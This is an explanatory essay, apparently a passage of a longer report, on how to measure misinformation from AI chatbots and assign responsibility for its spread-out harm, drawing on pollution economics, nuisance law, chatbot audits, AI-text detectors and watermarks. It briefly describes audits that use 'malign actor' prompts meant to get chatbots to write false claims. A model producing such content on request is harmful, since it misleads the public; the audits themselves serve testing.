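# Measuring and assigning responsibility for AI misinformation's diffuse harm to the shared information environment

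## Harm that falls on everyone's information and on no single victim

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Chatbots and other AI systems that write in ordinary language produce some of it when they answer questions, and they answer a great many. Most people who read a false answer lose little by it, but together the losses can leave a whole population worse informed and less trusting. This harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread so thinly over many people that no one person's share would support a lawsuit. It damages the information environment, which consists of the information a population shares and the sources and channels people use to find and check it. Attempts to measure this damage and assign responsibility for it borrow from two older fields, the valuation of pollution damage and the law of public nuisance, which deals with unreasonable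 interference with a right common to the general public.

One small, well-documented case is bixonimania, a made-up eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show students how material on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers, and described the experiment to Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Early in 2024, her team posted two blog entries and two preprints (papers that have not gone through peer review). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text includes a statement that the whole paper is made up.

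By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of these answers were to questions that never mentioned bixonimania. In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, the diagnosis came up only after she had ruled out more likely causes such as allergy. A peer-reviewed paper later cited the work and called bixonimania an emerging condition, which she thinks made it rank as even more credible.

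Nobody knows how many people encountered the fake diagnosis. The possible audience is the more than 40 million people who, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), bring health questions to ChatGPT each day. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 10,000 of them got a false diagnosis of this kind and spent $15 on blue-light glasses they did not need. Those 4,000 people a day would lose $60,000 in total, or about $22 million over a year, though each person would lose only $15.

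*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a man who read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and who ate sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he stayed in hospital for three weeks. His case might be hard to win, since he chose to experiment on himself, but unlike the glasses buyers' case, it has a victim, an injury and a hospital record.

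Chatbots can give faulty health answers even when no one has planted a hoax. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were rated "highly problematic". *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and found that the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Both tests assessed the chatbots' answers but not how many people acted on them, which is harder to measure.

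### Three kinds of loss

The most visible harm is false beliefs and what people do because of them, such as buying the glasses or putting off a visit to the doctor. AI text may be unusually good at producing such beliefs. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes how models often add causes and scientific-sounding reasons to a known myth, which make it more plausible and easier to remember. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* argues that readers take medical vocabulary itself as a sign of credibility. It cites a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health, covering 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, in which safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones written in clinical language. That finding is about filters and does not show how many human readers the same language deceives.

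People can also lose trust in information that is true. If 2 in 100 health pages are false, a reader who cannot tell good pages from bad ones can reasonably give any page 98% confidence. If 20 in 100 are false, her confidence should drop to 80%, even for accurate pages that have not changed. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) compares trust to a fishery because everyone depends on it, overuse depletes it, and it does not automatically recover. This comparison is the paper's own extension of work on fisheries and grazing land, so it offers a mechanism but is not evidence that trust has fallen. An assessor should count only the trust that reliable sources lose, because someone who stops believing an unreliable chatbot is better off.

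Checking misinformation also takes time. A patient spends half an hour looking for a second source, a doctor spends part of an appointment explaining that a condition is imaginary, and a journal's reviewers search for references that don't exist. Osmanovic Thunström mentions reports of rapidly growing numbers of fake references in academic papers. Each one takes up somebody's time even when the checker catches it and no reader believes it.

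These losses partly replace one another. Given the same false answer, a credulous reader believes it, a careful reader spends time checking it, and a cynical reader ignores it but also ignores the next true answer. An estimate that counts all three losses in full for every reader will therefore be too high, while one that counts only false beliefs will miss most of the harm to careful readers.

### Reliable information as a public good

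Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude those who do not pay, as with street lighting. A single fact may fail the second test, since a publisher can put it behind a paywall, but the general reliability of circulating information passes both. A person who has never bought a medical journal still benefits when most people around them believe mostly true things about medicine. Nobody can charge for that benefit, so markets tend to supply too little reliable information.

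Misinformation is the same problem from the cost side. It is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) builds this into a model of a market for content. Put simply, the cost to society of one more piece of low-quality content has three parts:

*social cost = producer's own cost + direct harm to consumers + (trust lost × value of a unit of trust)*

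The producer pays only the first part of the cost, and AI makes that part smaller. In the model, the density of pollution therefore rises as AI gets cheaper, which the paper calls a paradox of AI progress. People also check claims less than would be worthwhile for everyone together, because checking helps later readers but the checker gets nothing from them in return. This theoretical result gives the direction of the effects but not their size. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists misinformation among AI's externalities and calls the costs "diffuse and thus difficult to price".

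Two distinctions matter when adding up these harms. The first is between the person who asks a chatbot a question and everyone else. She is a party to the transaction, so her useless glasses look more like the result of a faulty product than like an externality in the strict sense. The externality begins with other people, such as the sister to whom she passes the diagnosis or the clinic that has to talk the sister out of it. The second distinction is between false answers and AI answers in general. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes a different externality, in which AI weakens people's reason to study things for their own purposes and so reduces what they add to general knowledge along the way. That loss may be large, but it shouldn't be counted as harm from misinformation because it would occur even if every AI answer were correct.

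### Why the people who lose do not sue

A person who suffers a loss can ordinarily sue whoever caused it. For the buyer of the glasses, suing is impractical because an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than $15. She may also lack standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury of her own, although her receipt is at least evidence of a loss. A neighbour who has only grown warier of health advice has no injury that a court would easily recognise, and someone who never used a chatbot but lives in a worse-informed town has an even weaker claim.

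In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, names these obstacles. The "threshold problem" is that each loss is small compared with the expense of challenging it. The "knowledge gap problem" is that people often do not notice the harm, and if they do, they cannot trace its cause. Bixonimania fits this description well, since a person who believes the diagnosis has no reason to complain about it. The "egocentrism problem" arises when individuals agree to a practice because they benefit personally, and so give up a right that would also have protected others had they exercised it.

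A distinction between three kinds of harm underlies these obstacles. Individual harm is a wrongful setback to the interests of an identifiable person, like the man with bromide poisoning. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group, and the $22 million in the example above would be one. Societal harm is a setback to an interest of society as a whole, beyond that sum. Smuha's examples of such interests are equality, democracy and the rule of law. Everyone has an interest in fair courts, including people who never enter one. She does not discuss false health answers, but a shared stock of trustworthy information seems to be the same type of interest.

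How far societal harm exceeds the sum of individual harms is debatable. An economist might reply that lost trust does eventually reach individuals, though not always the ones who read the false answer. An assessor can calculate collective harm by multiplication, but the product will leave out any truly societal harm, which needs separate evidence. Smuha expects this evidence to be hard to get because societal harm tends to appear late and build up from many repetitions, each fairly harmless.

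She proposes following environmental law, which stopped relying on injured individuals to go to court and added public oversight, public monitoring and rights that anyone can use without proving personal harm. EU law on AI has adopted only part of this approach. Heidi Lund, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds in *Collective Societal Risks* that the law still does not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems, and calls this a blind spot.

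Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, also uses pollution as an analogy, drawing on the common law of nuisance. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018), he calls it "algorithmic nuisance" when companies shift the socially unjustified costs of algorithmic decisions onto the populations those decisions affect. His examples are decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. One firm scores a person, other firms build on that score, and the person's chances shrink a little each time. Balkin compares this to throwing "just a little bit of pollutant in a river that everyone else uses".

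The idea is useful because it applies even when nobody has been careless. A hiring model that wrongly rejects many suitable people may be sensible for a company with few posts to fill, and the damage comes from the number of such judgments being made. Similarly, a chatbot that gets one health answer in a thousand wrong might well be more accurate than whatever its users consulted before, and its developer might have taken every reasonable precaution. If it gave a billion health answers a week, a million would still be wrong. Nuisance law has less trouble with that situation than negligence law does, and Balkin's remedy is to make firms bear the costs they now pass on.

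Tal Zarsky, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, stressed that the concept reaches companies that have no contract with the people they affect. The sister and the clinic had no such contract. But Balkin did not design the concept for misinformation, and in the same article he treats "fake news" separately, under the regulation of speech. He thinks the US Constitution leaves room for rules against algorithmic nuisance because they would target discrimination and manipulation. A false answer about eyelids consists only of words, so his argument offers less support for rules against it.

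### From the developer to the reader

Making "the firm" bear the cost requires specifying which firm. A model developer trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer builds a product or service on someone else's model. A user types the question, and a platform such as a search engine or social network may spread the answer. The eventual reader may never learn that an AI wrote it.

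America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September 2026, has most of these links. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its builders had help from two models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and that it bases its answers on official government sources. If it gave a wrong answer about a vaccine, the fault could lie with a model, the deployer's setup, or the agency page it drew on. Google, by contrast, develops the model behind AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and also runs the product and the search engine. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Business Standard) reports that Google removed some summaries after The Guardian found misleading guidance on subjects including the normal range for liver blood tests. Because Google filled all these roles, it did not have to negotiate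 with another company over who should make the correction.

The chain can also loop back to the models. Bixonimania began in blog posts and preprints, and models repeated it to users. It then appeared in a journal article, which served as further evidence for the models. Its inventor, the preprint server, the developers and the scientists who cited a paper they evidently had not read all played some part.

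Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) lists the owner, operator, retailer, hardware designer, operating-system designer and programmers, "to name only a few", as possible defendants when a robot or AI system causes harm. Balkin adds that each of them may foresee that some injury will happen some day without foreseeing the one that did. Responsibility tends to fall on whoever is least able to refuse it. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses AI companies of shifting it to individual users, and compares this with the emphasis on personal lifestyle in debates about climate change. The charge is polemical, but the economics behind it are sound. When a developer advises users to check every answer, they spend their own time catching its errors, and nobody's accounts include that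 time.

### How far the pollution analogy goes

In *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, Hopke (2026) wants the phrase "information pollution" in general use for mass-produced AI images, video and text, because it would draw attention to social and political harm. That argument is about persuasion, but an assessor needs to know whether methods developed for smoke and oil pollution work on misinformation.

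Much of the comparison with pollution holds. Dirty air and bad information both come from many sources, each responsible for a small share, and both harm many people, most of whom have no dealings with the source. The damage accumulates, often with a delay, so an act that is harmless once becomes harmful when repeated a million times. These features defeat individual lawsuits, and environmental law developed its public remedies in response to them.

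One difference from air pollution is that the law protects speech. Another is that people dispute what is true, whereas they rarely dispute whether a gas is sulphur dioxide. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, points out that the site's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could free patients from "medical tyranny". An assessor who takes official sources as the standard of truth would mark answers that match those agencies as correct, but many doctors might disagree.

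Everyday health questions raise the same difficulty. In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, McNeil (2026) observes that people mostly ask about topics such as magnesium for sleep or seed oils, where the research is thin, and that chatbots almost never reply that nobody knows. (McNeil founded a fact-checking service and so has an interest in the point.) A confident answer to an unsettled question is misleading, but checking it against a reference book won't show that it is false.

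Chatbots also give people accurate information. When the US government's chatbot, America.gov, opened, it contradicted several of President Trump's false claims, including the claim that he won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it soon stopped answering some political questions. Answering fewer questions can reduce errors, but in this case users lost accurate answers. A steelworks can filter its smoke and still make the same steel, but a language model produces accurate and false statements through the same process and delivers them to the same people. Its harm is therefore the net effect, measured by how much worse informed people are than they would have been without the model. The baseline for many users would have been a web search, which also has errors.

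Unlike people breathing polluted air, readers can also choose what to believe. A long tradition in free-speech thought relies on that choice. Hurwitz (2023) sums it up as the idea that the solution to bad speech is "more, better, speech", and calls it well established among judges and scholars. This solution works best when speech is public and opponents can reply. As McNeil notes, nobody else sees the answer in a private chat, so nobody challenges it. However, a developer can sometimes correct an error for all later users at once. When Illingworth put the bromide question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. Such a correction does not help people who read the earlier answer and still believe it.

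Misinformation is harder to measure than pollution mainly because it has no physical unit. A tonne of sulphur dioxide is the same substance whichever chimney it comes from, and a regulator can weigh it. For misinformation, a regulator could count the false statements a model produces, the times someone reads one, or the people who end up believing one, and the choice changes which developer looks worst. A developer with a very accurate model and a billion users may have the fewest errors per answer but the most errors read in total. Smuha grants that harms of this sort are less tangible than an oil spill, but thinks that even an abstract interest can be broken down into parts that someone can track, and cites an existing index that scores countries on the rule of law. A similar index could show whether a country's information environment is getting better or worse, but it would not measure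 a quantity of misinformation, so a tax or a damages award would have to be based on some other count.

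## Measuring how much false AI content is produced and seen

Estimating the effects of false AI content requires counting it first. Later steps multiply the count by an effect per exposure and a cost per effect, so a count that is five times too high makes the final estimate five times too high. The meaning of the count depends on its unit, the population and period it covers, and the baseline, which is what would have happened without the conduct in question.

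### The unit, the population and the period

False AI content can be measured by counting false answers, false articles, or views of either. In a private chat, the number of answers nearly equals the number of views, because one person reads each answer. For published text, the counts differ greatly. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them AI-generated, to spread 207 false claims, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The number of articles is about 17,000 times the number of claims, and neither count measures how many people read the articles. Views are usually the best unit for measuring harm to readers, but an article that nobody reads can still do damage if a chatbot draws on it, as the bixonimania preprints did.

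The measured error rate also depends on whether researchers count individual claims or whole answers. OpenAI checked a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic in 2025 and found that 12.9% of the individual claims made by GPT-4o, by then an older model, were incorrect, while 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The rate per answer tends to be higher because an answer may make seven or eight claims, any of which could be wrong.

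Results depend on the population studied because chatbots serve some people worse than others. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten leading chatbots in seven languages. The chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, a worse result than in English. Results also depend on the period studied, because companies update their models without much notice and the same model can give different answers on different days. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact therefore asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks.

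### The baseline

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a Berkeley report by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), advises developers and regulators to judge increases in risk against "appropriate base cases". For misinformation, the choice of base case can change the answer more than any improvement in how we count false content.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people in one country ask a chatbot a million news questions in a month and get 60,000 materially false answers. Without the chatbot, they would have taken 700,000 of those questions to a search engine and not asked the rest. Today's search results would have misled them 7% of the time, compared with 5% on a web with no AI-written pages. A more careful developer's chatbot would have given 40,000 false answers to the same million questions.

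| Baseline | False answers people would have met anyway | Excess due to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None (count every false answer) | 0 | 60,000 |
| No AI at all | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| The same questions taken to today's search engines | 49,000 | 11,000 |
| A more careful developer's chatbot | 40,000 | 20,000 |

If search misled people 9% of the time instead of 7%, they would have seen 63,000 false results through search, 3,000 more than through the chatbot.

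The no-AI baseline suits an assessor who wants to measure AI's overall effect on the information environment. But the web now contains AI-written pages, so the 5% has to come from older data or a guess. The search baseline shows whether people are better off with the chatbot than with what they would otherwise use. If they would otherwise ask a person, such as a pharmacist or librarian, an assessor can put the same questions to people in those jobs and to the chatbot, then mark the answers without knowing who or what gave them. Comparing the developer with a more careful one comes closest to assessing fault, because it isolates the errors the developer could have avoided.

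NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines. The US broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories pushed by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The search engines' AI summaries left them unchallenged more often than their ordinary links did. Compared with search, the chatbots therefore reduced people's exposure to these stories, while the summaries increased it.

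Both sides of that comparison used lenient marking. NPR passed a page of search results if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood. The chatbot score counted as failures only answers that did not challenge the story at all. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and added a note of doubt in the sixth paragraph. Readers who skim would be misled more often than either score implies.

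For the careful-developer baseline, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By the newer model's standard, 49 of the older model's 75 errors per hundred questions were avoidable, with a loss of two correct answers. Ordinary questions are easier, so the tradeoff would be different in daily use. Still, the example suggests that a developer's decision about when a model should decline to answer can affect the number of errors more than the model's factual knowledge does.

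### Audits that put set questions to chatbots

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of how AI assistants answer everyday news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not choose them to trip the assistants up. Copilot got even "Who is the Pope?" wrong, telling Dutch testers that the pope was Francis and giving the date of his death in the same answer.

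Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, but this includes true statements with a missing or irrelevant link. Significant accuracy problems, meaning serious misquotation or errors that could materially mislead a reader, appeared in 20%. The 20% figure is the better starting point for estimating misinformation, though some of the 14% of answers that lacked important context may also have misled people. NPR cites a finding by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who could not trace about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews to the sources cited for them, but an unsupported claim may well be true.

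Counting all significant problems rather than only factual errors can reverse the ranking of AI assistants. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, twice the rate of the next assistant. But it did best on factual accuracy, excluding quotations, with significant errors in 94 of 675 answers, compared with 135 of 678 for ChatGPT. A regulator who read the 76% as a rate of falsehood would wrongly conclude that Gemini made the most factual errors.

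The average also depends on the mix of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. A sample with more questions like the one about the earthquake would have produced a higher average. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few real users do, and the people marking the answers worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience. The study has no baseline because nobody put the same questions to a search engine.

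The 45% figure is also old. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the first round used mostly paid versions and the second used free ones. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the 45% figure still in use in July 2026, more than a year after the answers it describes. By then the companies had replaced the models that produced those answers.

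NewsGuard's regular audits test only whether chatbots repeat specific falsehoods. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten false claims circulating online and ask each chatbot about each claim in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true, and a "malign actor" prompt is designed to make the chatbot write misinformation. The analysts mark each chatbot's 30 answers as debunks, non-responses or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation.

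The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that chatbots repeated a false claim in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to zero because chatbots had gained access to web search and stopped declining questions. Correct debunks therefore rose too, from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard retested them in May.

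These rates vary widely from month to month. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) counted 94 false answers out of 330, or 28%, for June 2025. The rate was 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. Each round tests only ten claims from that month's news, so a single claim can shift the total. In June, six of the 11 chatbots accepted a story about a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly into Iran, which several reputable newspapers had also carried. The swings over these three months are probably due more to the choice of claims than to any change in the chatbots.

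Scores for single companies are less reliable still. TechBriefly (2025) lists the August 2025 results, which range from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, and The Decoder gives 16.67% for Gemini. Each chatbot was tested on 30 prompts, so these scores represent 3, 17 and 5 false answers. A score of 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 26%, so chance could explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, though not the gap between either of them and Pi. Dividing liability by error rate would require far larger samples.

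Full Fact's work shows that chatbots' accuracy depends heavily on the task. In its daily test, fact-checkers marked repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and none of the models repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were more mundane, such as an outdated figure or a rule from one part of the UK presented as if it applied in all four nations. When Full Fact asked chatbots about fresh claims and viral footage in August 2026, one of the videos showed a fire close to Glasgow's Central Station. Grok identified the scene as Tel Aviv under attack by Iranian missiles, and ChatGPT made the same mistake about the city and even named a street.

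### Adversarial prompts and ordinary use

In a typical NewsGuard round, a third of the prompts are malign, from someone trying to produce misinformation, and another third are leading, from someone who already believes it. Few real conversations fit either description. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot repeats a false claim for 15% of innocent prompts, 25% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones. Weighting the three equally, as the audit does, gives a rate of 33%. If 90% of the people who ask about such claims are innocent, 9% leading and 1% malign, the chatbot repeats the claim to about 16% of them. That rate covers only questions about falsehoods already in circulation. If one question in a hundred is about such a falsehood, these errors appear in about 0.16% of all answers.

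NewsGuard defends its prompts as "a feature, not a bug", arguing that people come to chatbots with fixed beliefs and that propagandists use chatbots to write at scale. Both points are true, so the audits are a fair test of safeguards. But a propagandist who asks for a false article and gets one has not been misled. The harm begins when he publishes it, so it belongs in counts of false articles and their views, not in counts of the errors that ordinary users encounter.

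Different prompts can produce very different results on the same subject. In March 2025, a NewsGuard audit that infoDOCKET (2025) summarises tested ten chatbots on 15 claims from the Pravda network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 responses. In Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, researchers report getting false claims only 5% of the time in their own test. They argue that users will meet this propaganda only if they ask in specific terms about an obscure topic that reliable outlets have ignored. NewsGuard generally attributes such discrepancies to timing. It tests claims in the month they are spreading, before chatbots can find fact-checks, so later replications will look better. Both results can be right, but the higher one describes hard questions at the worst time, and an assessor who applied it to a year of ordinary use would greatly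 overstate how many false claims users see.

Google made a similar complaint about NPR's test, calling the queries "rare" and not representative of normal use. Developers apply the same reasoning to their own tests. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic, though those prompts concern prohibited content rather than falsehood.

The obvious remedy is to sample real traffic, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o figure above. Its 20.6% is close to the 20% that EBU journalists found for ChatGPT on factual accuracy when it ran on the same model. The definitions differ, but the similar results are some reassurance that neither figure is far off for that period. Newer models do better. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses. Aigazine also gives 7.3% for the earlier GPT-5 Thinking, whereas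 OpenAI's own chart from 2025 put that model at 4.8%. The model was nominally the same, so the prompts or the marking had probably changed. In ten million answers, the adversarial rate of 35% would mean 3.5 million false ones, while 5.8% would mean 580,000.

Companies also fix the failures that auditors report to them. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which its search summaries had failed, those queries stopped producing a summary. That helps the few people who ask exactly those questions, but it makes the questions unreliable for the next audit. An auditor who wants comparable figures from year to year should withhold some questions from the companies.

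### How much published text AI has written

Audits cover what chatbots tell people in private. For public text, researchers have mostly tried to estimate how much AI wrote rather than how much is false.

One way to estimate how much text is written with AI is to look for words that suddenly become popular. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues examined some 15 million abstracts in the medical database PubMed. They used earlier years to project how often each word would appear in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as projected. For a group of such words, they also compared the actual and projected shares of abstracts containing at least one of them. AI use should account for most of the gap between the two shares. Because many AI-edited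 abstracts contain none of these words, the gap gives a minimum estimate of AI use, which was 13.5% of abstracts from 2024.

Liang and colleagues, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), measure word frequencies in known human text and known AI text, then find the mix of the two that best matches the text under study. For example, if a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences under study, the estimated AI share is (2 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1), or 20%. The full method, which uses many words at once, was applied to peer reviews for several AI conferences and suggested that chatbots had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

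Both methods describe a whole collection and cannot identify which individual documents were written by AI. They also need a sample of text from before chatbots, and they become less accurate as authors learn to delete the telltale words or start using them in their own writing.

None of these figures measures misinformation. A Korean cardiologist who asks a chatbot to polish the English of a sound abstract adds to the 13.5% without misleading anyone, and false articles written without AI aren't counted. Estimating how much text is both AI-written and false requires fact-checking a random sample of the AI-written text. If 20% of the articles on a set of websites are AI-written and checkers find that 5% of those are materially false, then 1% of all the articles are both AI-written and materially false.

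### When a detector's mistakes outnumber its finds

AI-text detectors are programs that assess documents one at a time, usually by how predictable the wording is. They seem more useful than word counts because they can pick out which documents to fact-check. But when AI text is rare, many of the documents they flag may be human-written.

If AI wrote 2,000 of 100,000 articles, its true share is 2%. A detector that catches 90% of the AI articles and wrongly flags 3% of the human ones would flag 1,800 AI articles and 2,940 human ones, or 4,740 in all. The apparent share would be 4.7%, more than twice the true share, and most of the flagged articles would have been written by humans. If AI had written half of the articles, the same detector would flag 46.5% of them, which is close enough to the true share for most purposes.

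When the error rates are known, simple arithmetic undoes the damage:

*true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)*

Here that is (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), which gives back the 2%. But the correction is only as accurate as the false-positive rate used. If the rate is really 3% but the assessor believes it is 2%, the corrected share comes out at 3.1%. If she believes it is 4%, the corrected share comes out at 0.9%.

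A detector's advertised error rate may not hold for the text being assessed. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they almost always recognized essays by American schoolchildren as human. An assessor should measure the false-positive rate on human writing from the same kind of source, ideally written before 2022.

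Fact-checking has the same weakness. According to Aigazine, OpenAI used an AI model with web access to check GPT-5.2's answers and reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect. If the checker wrongly labeled one in 200 true claims as incorrect, more than half of the reported errors could be its own. As models improve, the checker's mistakes will make up a larger share of the reported errors if its own error rate stays the same.

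### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark could nearly eliminate false positives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a common scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into two lists, one of them called green, and the model picks green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the rule can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary human writing, about 100 will be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance of at least 130 being green is about 1 in 90,000. A test with that threshold would wrongly flag about one of the 98,000 human articles in the example above, instead of 2,940.

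The larger problem with watermarks is the AI text they miss. They identify text only from developers who use them, as Google does for Gemini. Heavy rewording removes the watermark, people who run an open model on their own machines can switch it off, and outsiders generally need the developer's help to test for it. A count based on watermarks is therefore a minimum, and it makes a developer that marks its text look worse than one that doesn't.

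Another method uses provenance records, which are signed notes that a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attaches to a file, recording how the file was made. These notes are more common for pictures and video than for text. They often disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a platform that strips them, so a missing note proves nothing about how the file was made. Disclosure rules may add another partial record. An EU disclosure rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI-generated text published to inform the public, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026).

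### Who sees it, and who holds the data

Surveys are the easiest way to collect evidence on exposure. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes its headline figure from research by Ofcom, the UK media regulator. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as quoted by Advanced Television, found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news. The two figures do not conflict, because the surveys cover different populations and kinds of AI use, but an assessor who chose the Ofcom figure over the Reuters Institute's could double the estimated audience. Surveys also cannot count false answers, because people who believed a false answer mostly would not know it was false.

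Platforms know how often each public post appeared on a screen. Meta shares view counts for public posts with approved researchers through its Content Library, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines. View counts overstate how many people read a post, since one scrolled past in half a second may count the same as one read to the end.

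Browsing panels collect data independently of the platforms. Volunteers install software that records the pages they visit, and a research company weights the results to match the population. The Pew Research Center used a panel of 900 US adults to study Google searches in March 2025 and found that 18% of them produced an AI summary. How many people see false summaries depends on how often summaries appear as well as how often they are wrong. In NPR's test, Bing's summaries failed more often than Google's, but Bing showed them for fewer than half of the 30 questions, which limited their reach. Google showed them for all but three. However, browser software does not record activity in phone apps, where much chatbot use takes place, and people who agree to have their browsing recorded may not behave like those who refuse.

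The best data are the chatbot logs, which the developers hold. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues worked with OpenAI to sort a sample of conversations by topic, using automated classifiers so that no person had to read the messages. They found that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025 and that roughly a quarter of the classified messages sought information. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true.

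Outsiders can study only the conversations that users choose to share. WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats, came from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers keep the logs. These users are unlikely to resemble the public, and few people would donate a conversation about a private health problem. A developer could instead run an independent auditor's classifier on its own logs and release only the totals. That would protect users' privacy, but the auditor would need a way to check that the developer had drawn the sample fairly.

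## Estimating what false content does to beliefs, trust and behaviour

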